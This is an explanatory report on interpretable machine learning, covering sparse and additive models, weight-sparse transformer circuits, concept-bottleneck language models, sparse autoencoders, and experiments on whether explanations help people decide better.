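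Rudin also argues that complex neural networks have made little progress on noisy problems and cannot make much. Loan default is a noisy problem, since two borrowers with identical records can have different outcomes. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) finds that TabPFN-3 ranked borrowers better than CatBoost on 13 of 14 default data sets. Such a consistent result is hard to attribute to chance, and it shows that room for improvement remained even on noisy data. But the number of data sets on which a model does better is a poor measure of the size of the gain, and a lender would need to know how many defaults the gain prevents.

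### Where simple models lose most

Averages over hundreds of data sets don't show the few on which a simple model fails badly. Four properties of the data make a large loss of accuracy likely.

**Interactions.** In the commuter train example, an additive model without pair terms did no better than guessing. Adding pair terms fixes that case but not every case. Suppose an outcome is positive when an odd number of three yes-or-no features are true. Knowing any two features doesn't help predict the outcome, so an EBM with every possible pair term still does no better than guessing, while a tree with eight leaves is always right.

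**Many weak features.** Suppose the target is the sum of 100 standardised features, and every two of them have a correlation of $\rho$. The best linear model with $k$ of the features explains this share of the variance:

$$R^2 = \frac{k\,(1 + 99\rho)}{100\,\big(1 + (k-1)\rho\big)}.$$

| Correlation between features | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ with 10 of the 100 features | 10% | 57% | 92% |

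A sparse model works well if the features carry much of the same information and badly if each adds information the others lack. In real surveys, the features partly overlap. In the household income example, a short tree explained about half as much of the variance as the boosted ensemble.

A tree approximates a smooth effect with steps. If a feature is spread evenly over its range and has a straight-line effect, cutting it into $L$ equal steps loses $1/L^2$ of the variance the feature explains. Four steps lose about 6%, which may be acceptable. But a tree has to combine the steps of different features, so cutting three features into four steps each takes $4^3 = 64$ leaves. An additive model needs only 12 steps, and a linear model needs three coefficients. This is probably why trees did badly on the nearly linear data in the January 2026 benchmark.

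**Raw inputs.** The columns of a table already hold meaningful quantities, such as income or blood pressure. A single pixel or audio sample means almost nothing alone, and a pixel's meaning changes if the object moves. A model with a few terms therefore has no useful inputs to choose from until another method produces better features. Rudin accepts that complex networks dominate in vision and language, and attributes this to the lack of noise, since a picture that contains a chair always contains a chair.

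If a simple model loses accuracy because it misses an interaction, adding one term may fix this. If it misses a smooth effect, the developer may need a different kind of simple model. If the target depends on many weak, unrelated features, every sparse model will lose accuracy, and the developer has to accept either the loss or a longer model.

### What near-ties mean for explanations

In the noisy version of the age data, the noise put the height-only model in the Rashomon set but also left weight's coefficient anywhere between −1.93 and 0.05. One near-best model lowers the age estimate sharply as weight increases, another doesn't use weight, and a third raises the estimate slightly. A large Rashomon set makes it easier to find a simple model with good accuracy, but harder to conclude that the model's terms describe real relationships.

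Attribution has the same difficulty. For a child whose weight is one standard deviation above average, SHAP with independent replacement would give weight a score between −1.93 and 0.05, depending on which near-best model the developer had trained, and each score would have perfect fidelity to its own model.

*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) demonstrates this with an artificial credit score. The score starts at 850, gains 2.5 points for each unit of credit history, and loses 15 points per inquiry, 4 per late payment, and 100 times the share of available credit in use. Li trained several kinds of model on 10,000 cases and computed SHAP values for each model. These values match the average size of each feature's contribution.

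| | History | Inquiries | Late payments | Credit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True formula | 31.3 | 37.5 | 24.0 | 25.0 |
| Random forest | 29.6 | 35.8 | 22.4 | 24.0 |
| Support vector machine | 27.7 | 35.6 | 22.9 | 22.7 |
| Convolutional network | 35.4 | 37.8 | 25.4 | 22.6 |
| Recurrent network | 31.4 | 41.8 | 22.1 | 23.7 |

Li describes the models as equally accurate. The SHAP value for history ranges from 27.7 to 35.4, and some of the models reverse the order of the last two features. Li treats this as a weakness of single explanations, but much of the difference could come from the models themselves. If the convolutional network had learned an effect of history that was 13% too steep, its SHAP value would be 35.4, and the mistake would raise its MSE by only about 0.5% of the variance of the scores. The coefficients of five linear models with the same small mistakes would have differed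 in the same way.

How much this matters depends on the question. A lender that refuses a loan has to explain the model it used, so it doesn't matter that the reasons would have been different under another model. A researcher who wants to know whether credit history matters should look at the range of its effects across the Rashomon set. If credit history has a large positive effect in every near-best model, the conclusion doesn't depend on which one the researcher trained.

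A large set of near-best models also gives the developer a choice. Arslan and colleagues' program lists sparse trees from best to worst, so a hospital could pick the highest-ranked one that uses only measurements it already collects, or one that treats two groups of patients more equally. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, add that such a set stays valid if the data shift slightly, and that an organisation can switch to another model in the set if someone finds a way to manipulate the one in use. They also found that each additional near-best model an organisation publishes gives an attacker more information about the people in the training data.

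## Limiting the connections inside neural networks

Limiting a model's input features can work for tables, but not for text or images, where the relevant information changes position. For example, predicting how to close a string in Python code depends only on whether a single or a double quotation mark opened it. That mark may be three positions back in one program and 200 in another. A model that could read only five fixed positions would usually miss it, even though each prediction depends on very little of the text.

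Developers who want a simpler network can limit the number of connections, limit how many units are active at a time, or make predictions pass through units that stand for named concepts.

Most language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. Each position in the list is a *channel*. Attention layers copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers contain *neurons*, which compute new values from the channels of a single token. A neuron's *activation* is the value it produces for a given input.

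In an ordinary, or *dense*, transformer, nearly all the weights are non-zero, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One proposed cause is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. A person then learns very little from examining one neuron at a time.

### Holding most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers in which most connections don't exist. The work comes from OpenAI and appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. Each training step has two parts:

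1. Update all the weights in the usual way, to lower the prediction loss.
2. In each table of weights, keep the largest ones in absolute value and set the rest to zero.

The share of weights that the second part keeps starts at 100% and falls to its target over the first half of training. The two parts resemble the starting heuristic for best subset selection. Gao and colleagues also let only a quarter of the activations be non-zero at any point in the network. They kept a dense table of how likely each token is to follow another, because anyone can read such a table and the sparse weights then don't have to store it.

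The models learned from Python code that larger OpenAI models had written, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive. They are too weak by current standards to be useful for writing software.

### Pruning down to a circuit

Even a network with few connections is too large to understand all at once. Gao and colleagues therefore wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two continuations, and looked for the part of the network that each task needs, which they call a *circuit*. Its *nodes* are individual neurons, channels inside an attention layer, and points where a layer reads from or writes to a token's list of numbers. Its *edges* are the non-zero weights that connect nodes. For example, a neuron connected to one read point and one write point forms a circuit with three nodes and two edges.

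To find a circuit, they give each node $i$ a switch that depends on a trainable number $\tau_i$. The node stays if $\tau_i$ is positive. Otherwise, its activation is frozen at its average over the training text. With the network's own weights fixed, they then look for the switches that minimise

$$\text{task loss} + c \cdot (\text{number of nodes kept}),$$

where $c$ is the price of a node. A switch has no useful gradient, since a small change in $\tau_i$ usually does nothing, so the training pretends that the switch is a smooth curve when it computes gradients. Afterwards, a search adjusts the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches a target loss, normally 0.15. At that loss, the circuit gives the right answer a probability of about 86% (the geometric average over cases).

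The measure of interpretability is the geometric mean of the number of edges in each task's circuit, which keeps one large circuit from dominating the result. For two circuits of 10 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100, while the ordinary average is 505.

At the same pretraining loss, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense one. Freezing everything outside a circuit preserved performance on its task, while removing only the circuit badly damaged that performance.

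### Closing a quoted string

The clearest circuit handles the quotation marks from the start of this section. It has 12 nodes and nine edges:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to both `("` and `('`, so it detects an opening quote. A second neuron is positive for the double quote and negative for the single one, so it records the type.
2. Much later in the network, an attention head uses the detector to decide where to look. It compares a *query* from the last token with a *key* from every earlier token, and the detector supplies the key.
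3. The head copies the *value* from wherever it looks, and the type neuron supplies the value.
4. A positive result at the last token raises the probability of a closing double quote, and a negative result raises that of a single one.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the opening quote gets a score of 5 and nine other tokens get 0. Attention weights are proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$, so the quote gets $148/(148+9)$, or 94% of the weight. If a double quote has a value of +1, a single quote has −1, and the other tokens have 0, the head outputs +0.94 for a double quote and −0.94 for a single quote. The distance between the opening quote and the last token doesn't matter.

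The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. These components therefore probably have other functions on other text, and the description covers only their role in this task.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far. A high average indicates that one list is inside another. The average falls as the list gets longer, so a long list could make the model fail. Suppose the cut-off is 0.15. Two open brackets among ten tokens average 0.2, and the model closes both. Among 20 tokens they average 0.1, and it closes only one. When Gao and colleagues gave long lists to the unpruned network, it made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment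 made the network close two brackets when only one was needed.

Predicting a new error is much better evidence for an explanation than reproducing answers the model already gives. But the researchers chose three of the 20 tasks for close study because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work. The bracket circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the description add another 1,217. The researchers could only partly explain how the model does the third task, which is tracking whether a variable holds text or a set.

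### What the sparse models cost

In the main comparison, the sparse models are more interpretable than the dense models and predict text equally well. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability.

Better software could reduce this inefficiency but not remove it. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered non-zero weights don't form blocks. On the H100 chip, the circuits for block multiplication perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse networks of this kind can never be as efficient as dense ones.

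At a fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Increasing the total size while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better, because training can select the few connections from more possibilities. Training on more text is less helpful, since it improves the predictions but generally makes the circuits larger. Keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remains unsolved. In a forum post of the same name (2025), Gao gives the long-term aim as a fully interpreted model at the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and says the method is unlikely to be used directly in training frontier models.

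### When a small circuit misdescribes the network

A sparse network computes its outputs using its weights, just as a linear model does using its coefficients. A pruned circuit is a simplification made after training, so it can misrepresent how the original network works.

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, independently repeated the work on models trained on children's stories and mostly reproduced the main result. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two pronoun tasks. On a third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked readable.

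Drori then pruned for a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. There was no reason to expect the network to contain a circuit for this, but pruning found one with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" needed about ten. Searching through enough combinations of nodes can evidently produce behaviour that the network never had.

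Some nodes also changed meaning. One responded to men's names in the full network but to women's names, with the opposite sign, in the pruned network. In another circuit, pruning removed the part that computes where to attend, although the full network relied on it.

The most telling test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name. Drori pruned using only sentences with one man and one woman. In these, a circuit can get the right pronoun by either of two rules, using the first name's gender or taking the opposite of the second name's gender. With two men or two women, the second rule is always wrong. The full network was right in 81% of such cases, so it must mostly have used the first rule. Many of the 77 pruning runs that reached the target loss produced circuits that were almost always wrong in these cases.

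A comment on Drori's post describes a likely mechanism. Suppose four nodes add +5, −4, +3 and −3 to an output, for a total of +1. Removing the last two together leaves the total unchanged, so they look irrelevant, but removing either one alone changes it by 3. Pruning searches for sets of nodes whose effects cancel like this. The commenter recommends removing random or deliberately awkward subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes, which would expose the cancellation.

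These results don't apply directly to OpenAI's circuits. Drori replaced removed nodes with zero instead of their average because this gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, the simple pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. Drori blames the pruning method and doesn't treat the results as evidence against sparse training. Gao and colleagues accept that their circuits would fail a stricter test, in which any activation considered irrelevant under the explanation can be set to any value it normally takes. The bracket circuit's successful predictions therefore support it more strongly than its size does.

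### Reading one weight at a time

Pruning starts from a task that somebody chose, and a weight may do something else on other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, test whether a short description can say when a single weight matters across ordinary text. For each weight in their sample, they do the following:

1. Set the weight to zero and find the places in the text where the model's predictions change most.
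2. Give those places to a large language model, which writes up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at what they have in common.
3. Test each function $f$ by removing the weight everywhere except where $f$ says it matters.
4. Keep the best function, and test it again on new text.

The main score is

$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_{\varnothing} - L_0},$$

where $L_0$ is the loss of the intact model, $L_{\varnothing}$ the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ the loss when the weight works only where $f$ applies. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it only at the words "import" and "from" cuts the increase to 0.0001. Recovery is then 90%. Restoring the weight everywhere *except* at those words should recover almost nothing. A weight passes if the function recovers at least 75% of the loss, its opposite recovers at most 25%, and the function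 applies to no more than half the text.

| Model | Passes on one new piece of text | Passes reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense, general text | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages count only non-zero weights. The two story models make the fairest comparison because they have the same design and training text. The stricter test in the last column lowers every figure but increases the ratio of sparse to dense. The ICML 2026 listing for *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* gives 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones, which matches the middle column. The paper's abstract gives 12% to 31% for sparse models, which matches neither column.

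Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that most of the parameters in a sparse model have an explanation if one counts the zeros. This is true but not very informative, since it would hold for a model with 99% zeros even if nobody understood any of the remaining weights. The test also somewhat favours sparse models, because a dense network spreads its computation across many more weights, and removing one often has an effect too small to measure.

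Describing when a weight matters doesn't explain what it computes. Most of the successful functions just check for particular tokens, and few look more than two or three tokens away. Weights that depend on meaning, or on something much earlier in the text, would fail the test even if a person could understand them. The pass rate also varies by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the functions, although the ranking of the four models being compared stays the same.

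### Passing predictions through named concepts

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, limit neither the weights nor the inputs. Their model, Steerling-8B, has eight billion parameters and comes from Guide Labs. It is a *diffusion* language model, which learns by filling in hidden tokens and writes text in blocks of 64 tokens. Just before the output, Guide Labs added a module that breaks the network's internal state $h$ into three parts:

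$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon.$$

Each $K_i$ is a list of numbers that stands for a named concept, such as Mediterranean cuisine or a formal tone, and $k_i$ is how strongly the concept is present. There are over 33,000 named concepts, and a separate model labelled the training text with them. The $U_j$ stand for about three times as many unnamed concepts, which the network learned on its own. The residual $\varepsilon$ is the rest of $h$. Since the score for each possible output token is a linear function of $h$, it splits exactly into contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts and the residual.

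The exactness is a weaker guarantee than it appears, because the residual is defined as the difference between $h$ and the concept terms, so the sum would be exact even if the concepts were meaningless. The share of the prediction that goes through named concepts matters more. Guide Labs reports that concepts account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions, but this includes unnamed concepts. If named concepts contribute 3 to a score, unnamed concepts 6 and the residual 1, concepts account for 90% of the total, but a reader can describe only 30% in words. Guide Labs also tried removing the residual, but kept it because the model performed much worse without it.

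A named concept may encode more than its name suggests. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. A language model rated how well the tokens that a concept promotes fit its name, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the billions of weights that decide which concepts are active remain as hard to interpret as in any other transformer. They claim interpretability only for specific questions about an output.

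### The accuracy cost of the concept module

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on about 1.35 trillion tokens. The company reports average benchmark scores within roughly 10% of those of similarly sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. This comparison doesn't isolate how much the concepts lower the scores, because the models also differ in training text, amount of training and basic design.

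The better evidence comes from smaller models, which Guide Labs trained with and without the module across a thousandfold range of computation. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module worsens performance by a small amount that does not grow with scale, but the fitted curves are too uncertain to settle this. For standard language models, the estimated loss with unlimited data and model size is 1.86 without the module (90% interval about 1.52 to 1.93) and 1.19 with it (about 0.49 to 1.59). These estimates would mean that the interpretable model eventually predicts much better, but the intervals overlap. The curve for models with the module looks too steep partly because the concept list has a fixed length. The list takes up 89% of the parameters in the smallest models and 4% in Steerling-8B, so it worsens the performance of small models far more.

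The module is also meant to let users steer the text by strengthening a concept. Near the end of the main training run, this worked less well than asking for the concept in the prompt. Steering brought out the concept more strongly (1.07 out of 2, against 0.91 for prompting) but produced lower-quality text (0.97 against 1.59). Guide Labs said this was because the model had never been trained with such interventions, and added a training phase for them.

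The developer made all these measurements. An independent test could start with the steering, which needs only the model and a list of concepts.

### The case against explaining afterwards

Madsen and colleagues argue that post hoc methods look for structure that ordinary training never created. They say an attribution's scores should predict what happens when someone changes the input or an internal value, and that the change should be of a kind that appeared in the model's training. Replacing a word with zeros fails the second requirement in most language models. Steerling-8B has a suitable replacement in the mask token, which hid words during its training.

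Steerling-8B was trained on masked text, so the mask is a better reference value than an arbitrary one. But Guide Labs computes the model's input scores with integrated gradients, which also run the model on mixtures of a word and the mask, such as 40% one and 60% the other. Training didn't include these mixtures. Masking a word and recording the change would better meet the requirement to test the model only on the kinds of input it was trained on.

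They also object that two equally accurate models can give contradictory explanations, and propose a fixed list of concepts as the remedy. A shared list makes explanations easier to compare, but two training runs could still give the same concept quite different contributions.

### Decomposing a dense model

Researchers who study existing models most often use *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild the activations at one place in a frozen model from a few active units:

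$$z = \text{sparse}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d.$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt one, and $W_e$, $W_d$, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are trained numbers. The function "sparse" sets most entries of $z$ to zero. Each remaining entry is a *feature*, which a researcher interprets by looking at the text that activates it. There can be millions of features, far more than channels, but only a few are active for any one token. This method limits the number of active units, whereas a weight-sparse model limits the connections.

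The rebuilt activation $\hat{h}$ never matches the original $h$ exactly, so $h = \hat{h} + \text{error}$. This has the same form as Steerling-8B's decomposition, with the error in place of the residual, but Guide Labs trained the concepts and the network together.

To see how much the error matters, researchers run the model with $\hat{h}$ in place of $h$ and measure the increase in its prediction loss. They often report this as a share:

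$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{replaced}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}},$$

where $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss with the activation set to zero. Suppose the original loss is 3.0, the loss after replacement is 3.2 and the loss with zeros is 8.0. The share is 96%, which sounds excellent, but only because deleting the activation does so much damage. An increase of 0.2 could be the difference between a model and a much smaller one. The average also hides rare failures. If the features rebuild everything except the type of an opening quote, the overall loss barely changes, and an explanation based on them would miss the one fact that closing the string depends on.

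Low replacement loss also doesn't mean the features are the right units, because a feature can help rebuild an activation without the model using it. Madsen and colleagues cite 2026 experiments in which autoencoders trained from different random starting points found different features, and random versions did as well as trained ones on some standard tests.

Features at one place in a model don't show how it reaches an answer, so researchers also trace the connections between features. Gao and colleagues report that earlier circuits made of autoencoder features had thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges. *Attribution graphs* are easier to read. They show how strongly each active feature affects later ones for a single prompt. Their features come from *transcoders*, which imitate what an MLP layer computes instead of rebuilding its activations. Researchers have made these graphs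 for commercial models, which no weight-sparse transformer comes close to matching. But the graphs do not fully explain why an attention head attends to particular tokens, which is half of the quotation mark circuit. The connections are also too noisy to read across all prompts at once, so each prompt needs its own graph.

| Approach | Change to the model | What a person reads | What stays unexplained |
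|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformer | Most weights held at zero in training | Nodes and edges of a circuit | Everything that pruning removed |
| Steerling-8B | A concept module before the output | Contributions of named concepts | Unnamed concepts, the residual, and how concepts become active |
| Sparse autoencoder | None | Active features at one place | The error, and links between places |
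| Attribution graph | None | Links between features for one prompt | The error, and much of attention |

Drori guesses that attribution graphs are more faithful than pruned circuits, because researchers do not build the graphs by directly minimising the loss on a task. Drori suggests testing this by looking for new prompts on which a graph predicts the wrong behaviour.

### Linking a sparse model to a dense one

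OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes two ways to address the inefficiency of sparse models, which are to train them more efficiently or to extract sparse circuits from existing dense models. Gao and colleagues first attempted extraction with *bridges*. They train a sparse model alongside an already trained dense model with the same number of layers. Before each attention and MLP layer, one bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another translates in the other direction.

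Training rewards accurate translation. It also penalises any difference between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other. With four attention and four MLP layers, there are $2^8 = 256$ ways to choose which model supplies each layer, but training covers only hybrids that switch models once.

For the quotation mark task, the researchers took text with a double quote and set one channel of the sparse model to the value it has for a single quote. They translated this change through the bridge and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. In a second test, they edited a channel that marks lines ending in a colon, such as `while True:`. The effect went in the expected direction but was weaker.

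The dense model therefore contains information that corresponds to these two channels, and changing that information affects the output. This does not establish that the dense model works through the same steps. A bridged sparse model is still a surrogate, but it must match the original at every layer, which is much harder than matching only its outputs. The researchers also picked both channels by hand and call the results preliminary.

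Other methods start from an existing dense model. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) continue training models of up to seven billion parameters until attention uses only about 0.4% of its connections, and report no increase in the pretraining loss. In a text of 1,000 tokens, an attention head can link about 500,000 pairs of tokens. If the reduction were even, about 2,000 links would remain, or two per token. Having fewer connections makes it much easier to trace where information comes from, and the method takes far less computation than training with sparse weights, but it doesn't simplify the neurons that process the information. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that autoencoders and sparse training both need a lot of extra computation, and propose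 decomposing the dense model's weights instead.

Gao and colleagues suggest saving computation by explaining only part of a model's behavior. A developer could train a bridged sparse model only on the inputs that matter most for safety, such as requests that a model should refuse, so the sparse model would have much less to learn. But Drori's pronoun circuits matched the network on the sentences used to find them and failed on slightly different ones, so a developer would also have to test the explanation on requests unlike those in the training set.

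## Testing whether people understand the model and decide better

To find out whether an explanation helps people, researchers have to watch them use it, and the result depends on the task. A linear model with two coefficients or a circuit with nine edges looks easy to understand, but its size doesn't show what readers learn from it. The fidelity tests described earlier don't show this either, because they only compare an explanation with the model.

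### Three tasks

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Suppose the model predicts $1.2 million for an apartment that sold for $0.9 million. A participant first guesses that the model will predict $1.0 million, then sees its prediction and estimates that the apartment sold for $1.1 million.

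| Task | Measure | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model's output | Gap between the guess and the model's prediction (smaller is better) | $0.2 million |
| Noticing a mistake | Gap between the person's own estimate and the model's prediction when the model is badly wrong (larger is usually better) | $0.1 million |
| Making a better decision | Gap between the person's own estimate and the true price (smaller is better) | $0.2 million |

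This participant corrects a third of the model's error by moving $0.1 million away from its prediction. If the model had been right, the same adjustment would have introduced an error. Agreement with a model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing when the model was right. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), for example, explanations of what would change a prediction raised agreement from 3.16 to 3.48 even in the group with low perceived accuracy. That is an improvement only if the extra agreement was with correct predictions.

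### Two or eight features, visible or hidden coefficients

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with laypeople recruited online. In the first, everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. Four groups also saw a model's predictions, which were the same for each group, and only the presentation of the model varied. The model used either two of the facts (size and number of bathrooms) or all eight, and the screen either showed or hid its coefficients. A fifth group had no model. The later experiments changed parts of this design.

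| Experiment | People | Main change | Predicting the model | Following it on ordinary apartments | Correcting a large error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | None | Best with two visible coefficients | No significant difference | Worse with visible coefficients |
| 2 | 750 | Lower prices, typical of the whole country | Best with two visible coefficients | No significant difference | Worse with visible coefficients |
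| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before meeting the model | Not tested | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people got a warning about unusual apartments | Not tested | Not tested | Worse with visible coefficients, but only without the warning |

The column on following the model compares two visible coefficients with eight hidden ones. In the first two experiments, people with a model estimated the prices of ordinary apartments better than people without one. On average, they would have done even better by copying the model's predictions.

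The large errors came from the coefficient for bathrooms, because the model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of how many bedrooms the apartment had. For an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the two extra bathrooms added $700,000. People who could see this coefficient stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who couldn't. The researchers had invented that apartment, so it had no true price. But on a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the coefficients made larger errors.

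Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, the warning about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms improved people's estimates and left no significant difference between those who saw the coefficients and those who didn't. The third experiment suggests that asking users for their own estimate before showing them the model may also help.

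Visible coefficients still helped the researchers, who found the model's weakness by reading them and then chose apartments that would expose it. A developer can find errors the same way before anyone uses the model, even if users later miss those errors in individual cases.

In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients did worst at predicting the model's output, following its predictions and estimating prices. This comparison was not planned, so it is weaker evidence than the planned ones, but it favours models with few coefficients when people can see them.

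### What a control group must see

A study can isolate the effect of an explanation only if its control group sees the same cases and predictions without the explanation. If the control group sees only the cases, people given explanations may do better just because they copied the predictions. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), which tests language models as stand-ins for people, uses a control without predictions and acknowledges that it measures the combined effect of predictions and explanations. That kind of control can still show whether the model helps at all.

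A third kind of control is a placebo, an explanation that looks real but contains no information. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) used one in an experiment with 796 people. Each participant compared ten pairs of models that predicted the prices of Airbnb listings, and judged which model in each pair would be more accurate in practice. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The New York model was the right answer because the test used New York listings.

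Participants saw bar charts of feature importance from ridge regression, the lasso, SHAP applied to a more complex model, or random numbers. Some saw models with 19 numeric features, and others saw models with those features and eight more, most of them categorical. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Chart | 19 features | 27 features |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5 | 60.2 |
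| Ridge regression | 55.1 | 46.7 |
| Lasso | 54.1 | 54.3 |
| SHAP | 52.6 | 69.5 |

With 27 features, people given SHAP explanations scored about nine points higher than people given random charts as a placebo. The SHAP group beat guessing by almost 20 points, and the placebo group beat it by 10. Dinu and colleagues suggest that people with random charts chose the model with the lower error shown on screen, which was right in six of the ten pairs. Ridge regression did worse than the placebo with 27 features, although it had the highest score with 19.

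The experiment compared simple models directly with attributions, and neither was consistently better. It can't fully separate their effects, because each kind of chart described a different model. The researchers matched the models' validation accuracy, but ridge regression may still have used the features in ways that misled people. They found no evidence that the number of features in the chart, from one to 19, affected people's choices. This doesn't contradict the apartment experiments, where fewer features helped people predict a model's output, because choosing the better of two models is a different task.

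### Why trust and preference are not enough

It is easier to ask people whether they understand a model than to test them, but people who say they understand it can still be wrong about what it will do next. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a study with 128 participants, written explanations raised average ratings of perceived understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and of perceived trust from 3.76 to 4.01.

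Ratings can also differ from behaviour. In the first apartment experiment, people reported 0.25 points more confidence (out of 5) in the model with two visible coefficients than in the one with eight hidden coefficients, but they followed both models equally closely. The difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested eight versions of Shapley values with 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. The participants made 3,735 reviews of financial and medical risk cases, each with one of the versions or with no explanation. None of the versions reliably made their decisions more accurate, but three raised the odds of greater confidence by 49% to 58%. The largest increase came from conditioning on the known features, which changes the sign of weight's score in the age example.

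The study does not rule out a useful gain in accuracy. For the version with the best result, the odds of a correct decision were 1.19 times those without an explanation, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.81 to 1.74. If analysts were right 80% of the time without explanations, this interval would put their accuracy with explanations between 76% and 87%.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, compared ratings with a test of understanding. They showed 200 people graphs of measurements over time, with highlighting meant to mark the part that determined a simulated AI's classification. The highlighting overlapped that part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on which of four groups a person was in. After 20 training cases with feedback, people predicted the AI's answers on 20 new cases.

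Participants predicted the AI's answers less accurately when the highlighting had 70% or 55% fidelity than when it had 100%, while the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants predicted well above chance. Participants' ratings of their own understanding matched their test results only in the group with perfect highlighting. Users of a real attribution method usually can't check its fidelity, so they can't tell whether their sense of understanding is reliable. Some participants also predicted the AI's answers accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it had used, so a thorough test should ask people both to predict the answers and to describe the pattern.

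Explanations also take time. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) reports a clinical decision-support experiment in which the average time per case rose from 36.0 seconds without an explanation to 43.1 seconds with one that combined text and images. People spent no longer on cases with incorrect explanations, which suggests that the errors did not make them look more closely.

### Newer evidence on simple models

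Experiments from 2026 test parts of the comparison between simple models and attributions. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) showed 340 people a linear model, a decision tree, or both, as surrogates for the same small neural network. Participants had to predict the network's output, and to change one feature so that the output changed.

The linear model helped more with wine quality, where the relationships were close to linear, and the tree helped more with mushrooms, where the relationships were not. This matches the earlier advice to choose a model's form to suit the data. But people found the tree harder to recall than to read, and their predictions were less accurate when they couldn't see it. Developers who expect users to memorise a model should therefore test them without it. With either surrogate, people found it harder to change the output than to predict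 it.

An inherently interpretable model can also be hard to read. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tests an additive model in which a feature can have several curves, and the values of other features determine which one applies. After receiving instructions, 25 participants answered 83.2% of warm-up questions correctly but only 54% of those on real-world tasks. They did even worse with heatmaps. The curves describe the model's calculation exactly, so the mistakes came from misreading them.

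*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compares an additive model with SHAP on the same prediction task. It measures what a computer can reconstruct from the explanations and does not test what people learn from them.

### Which kinds of complexity slow readers down

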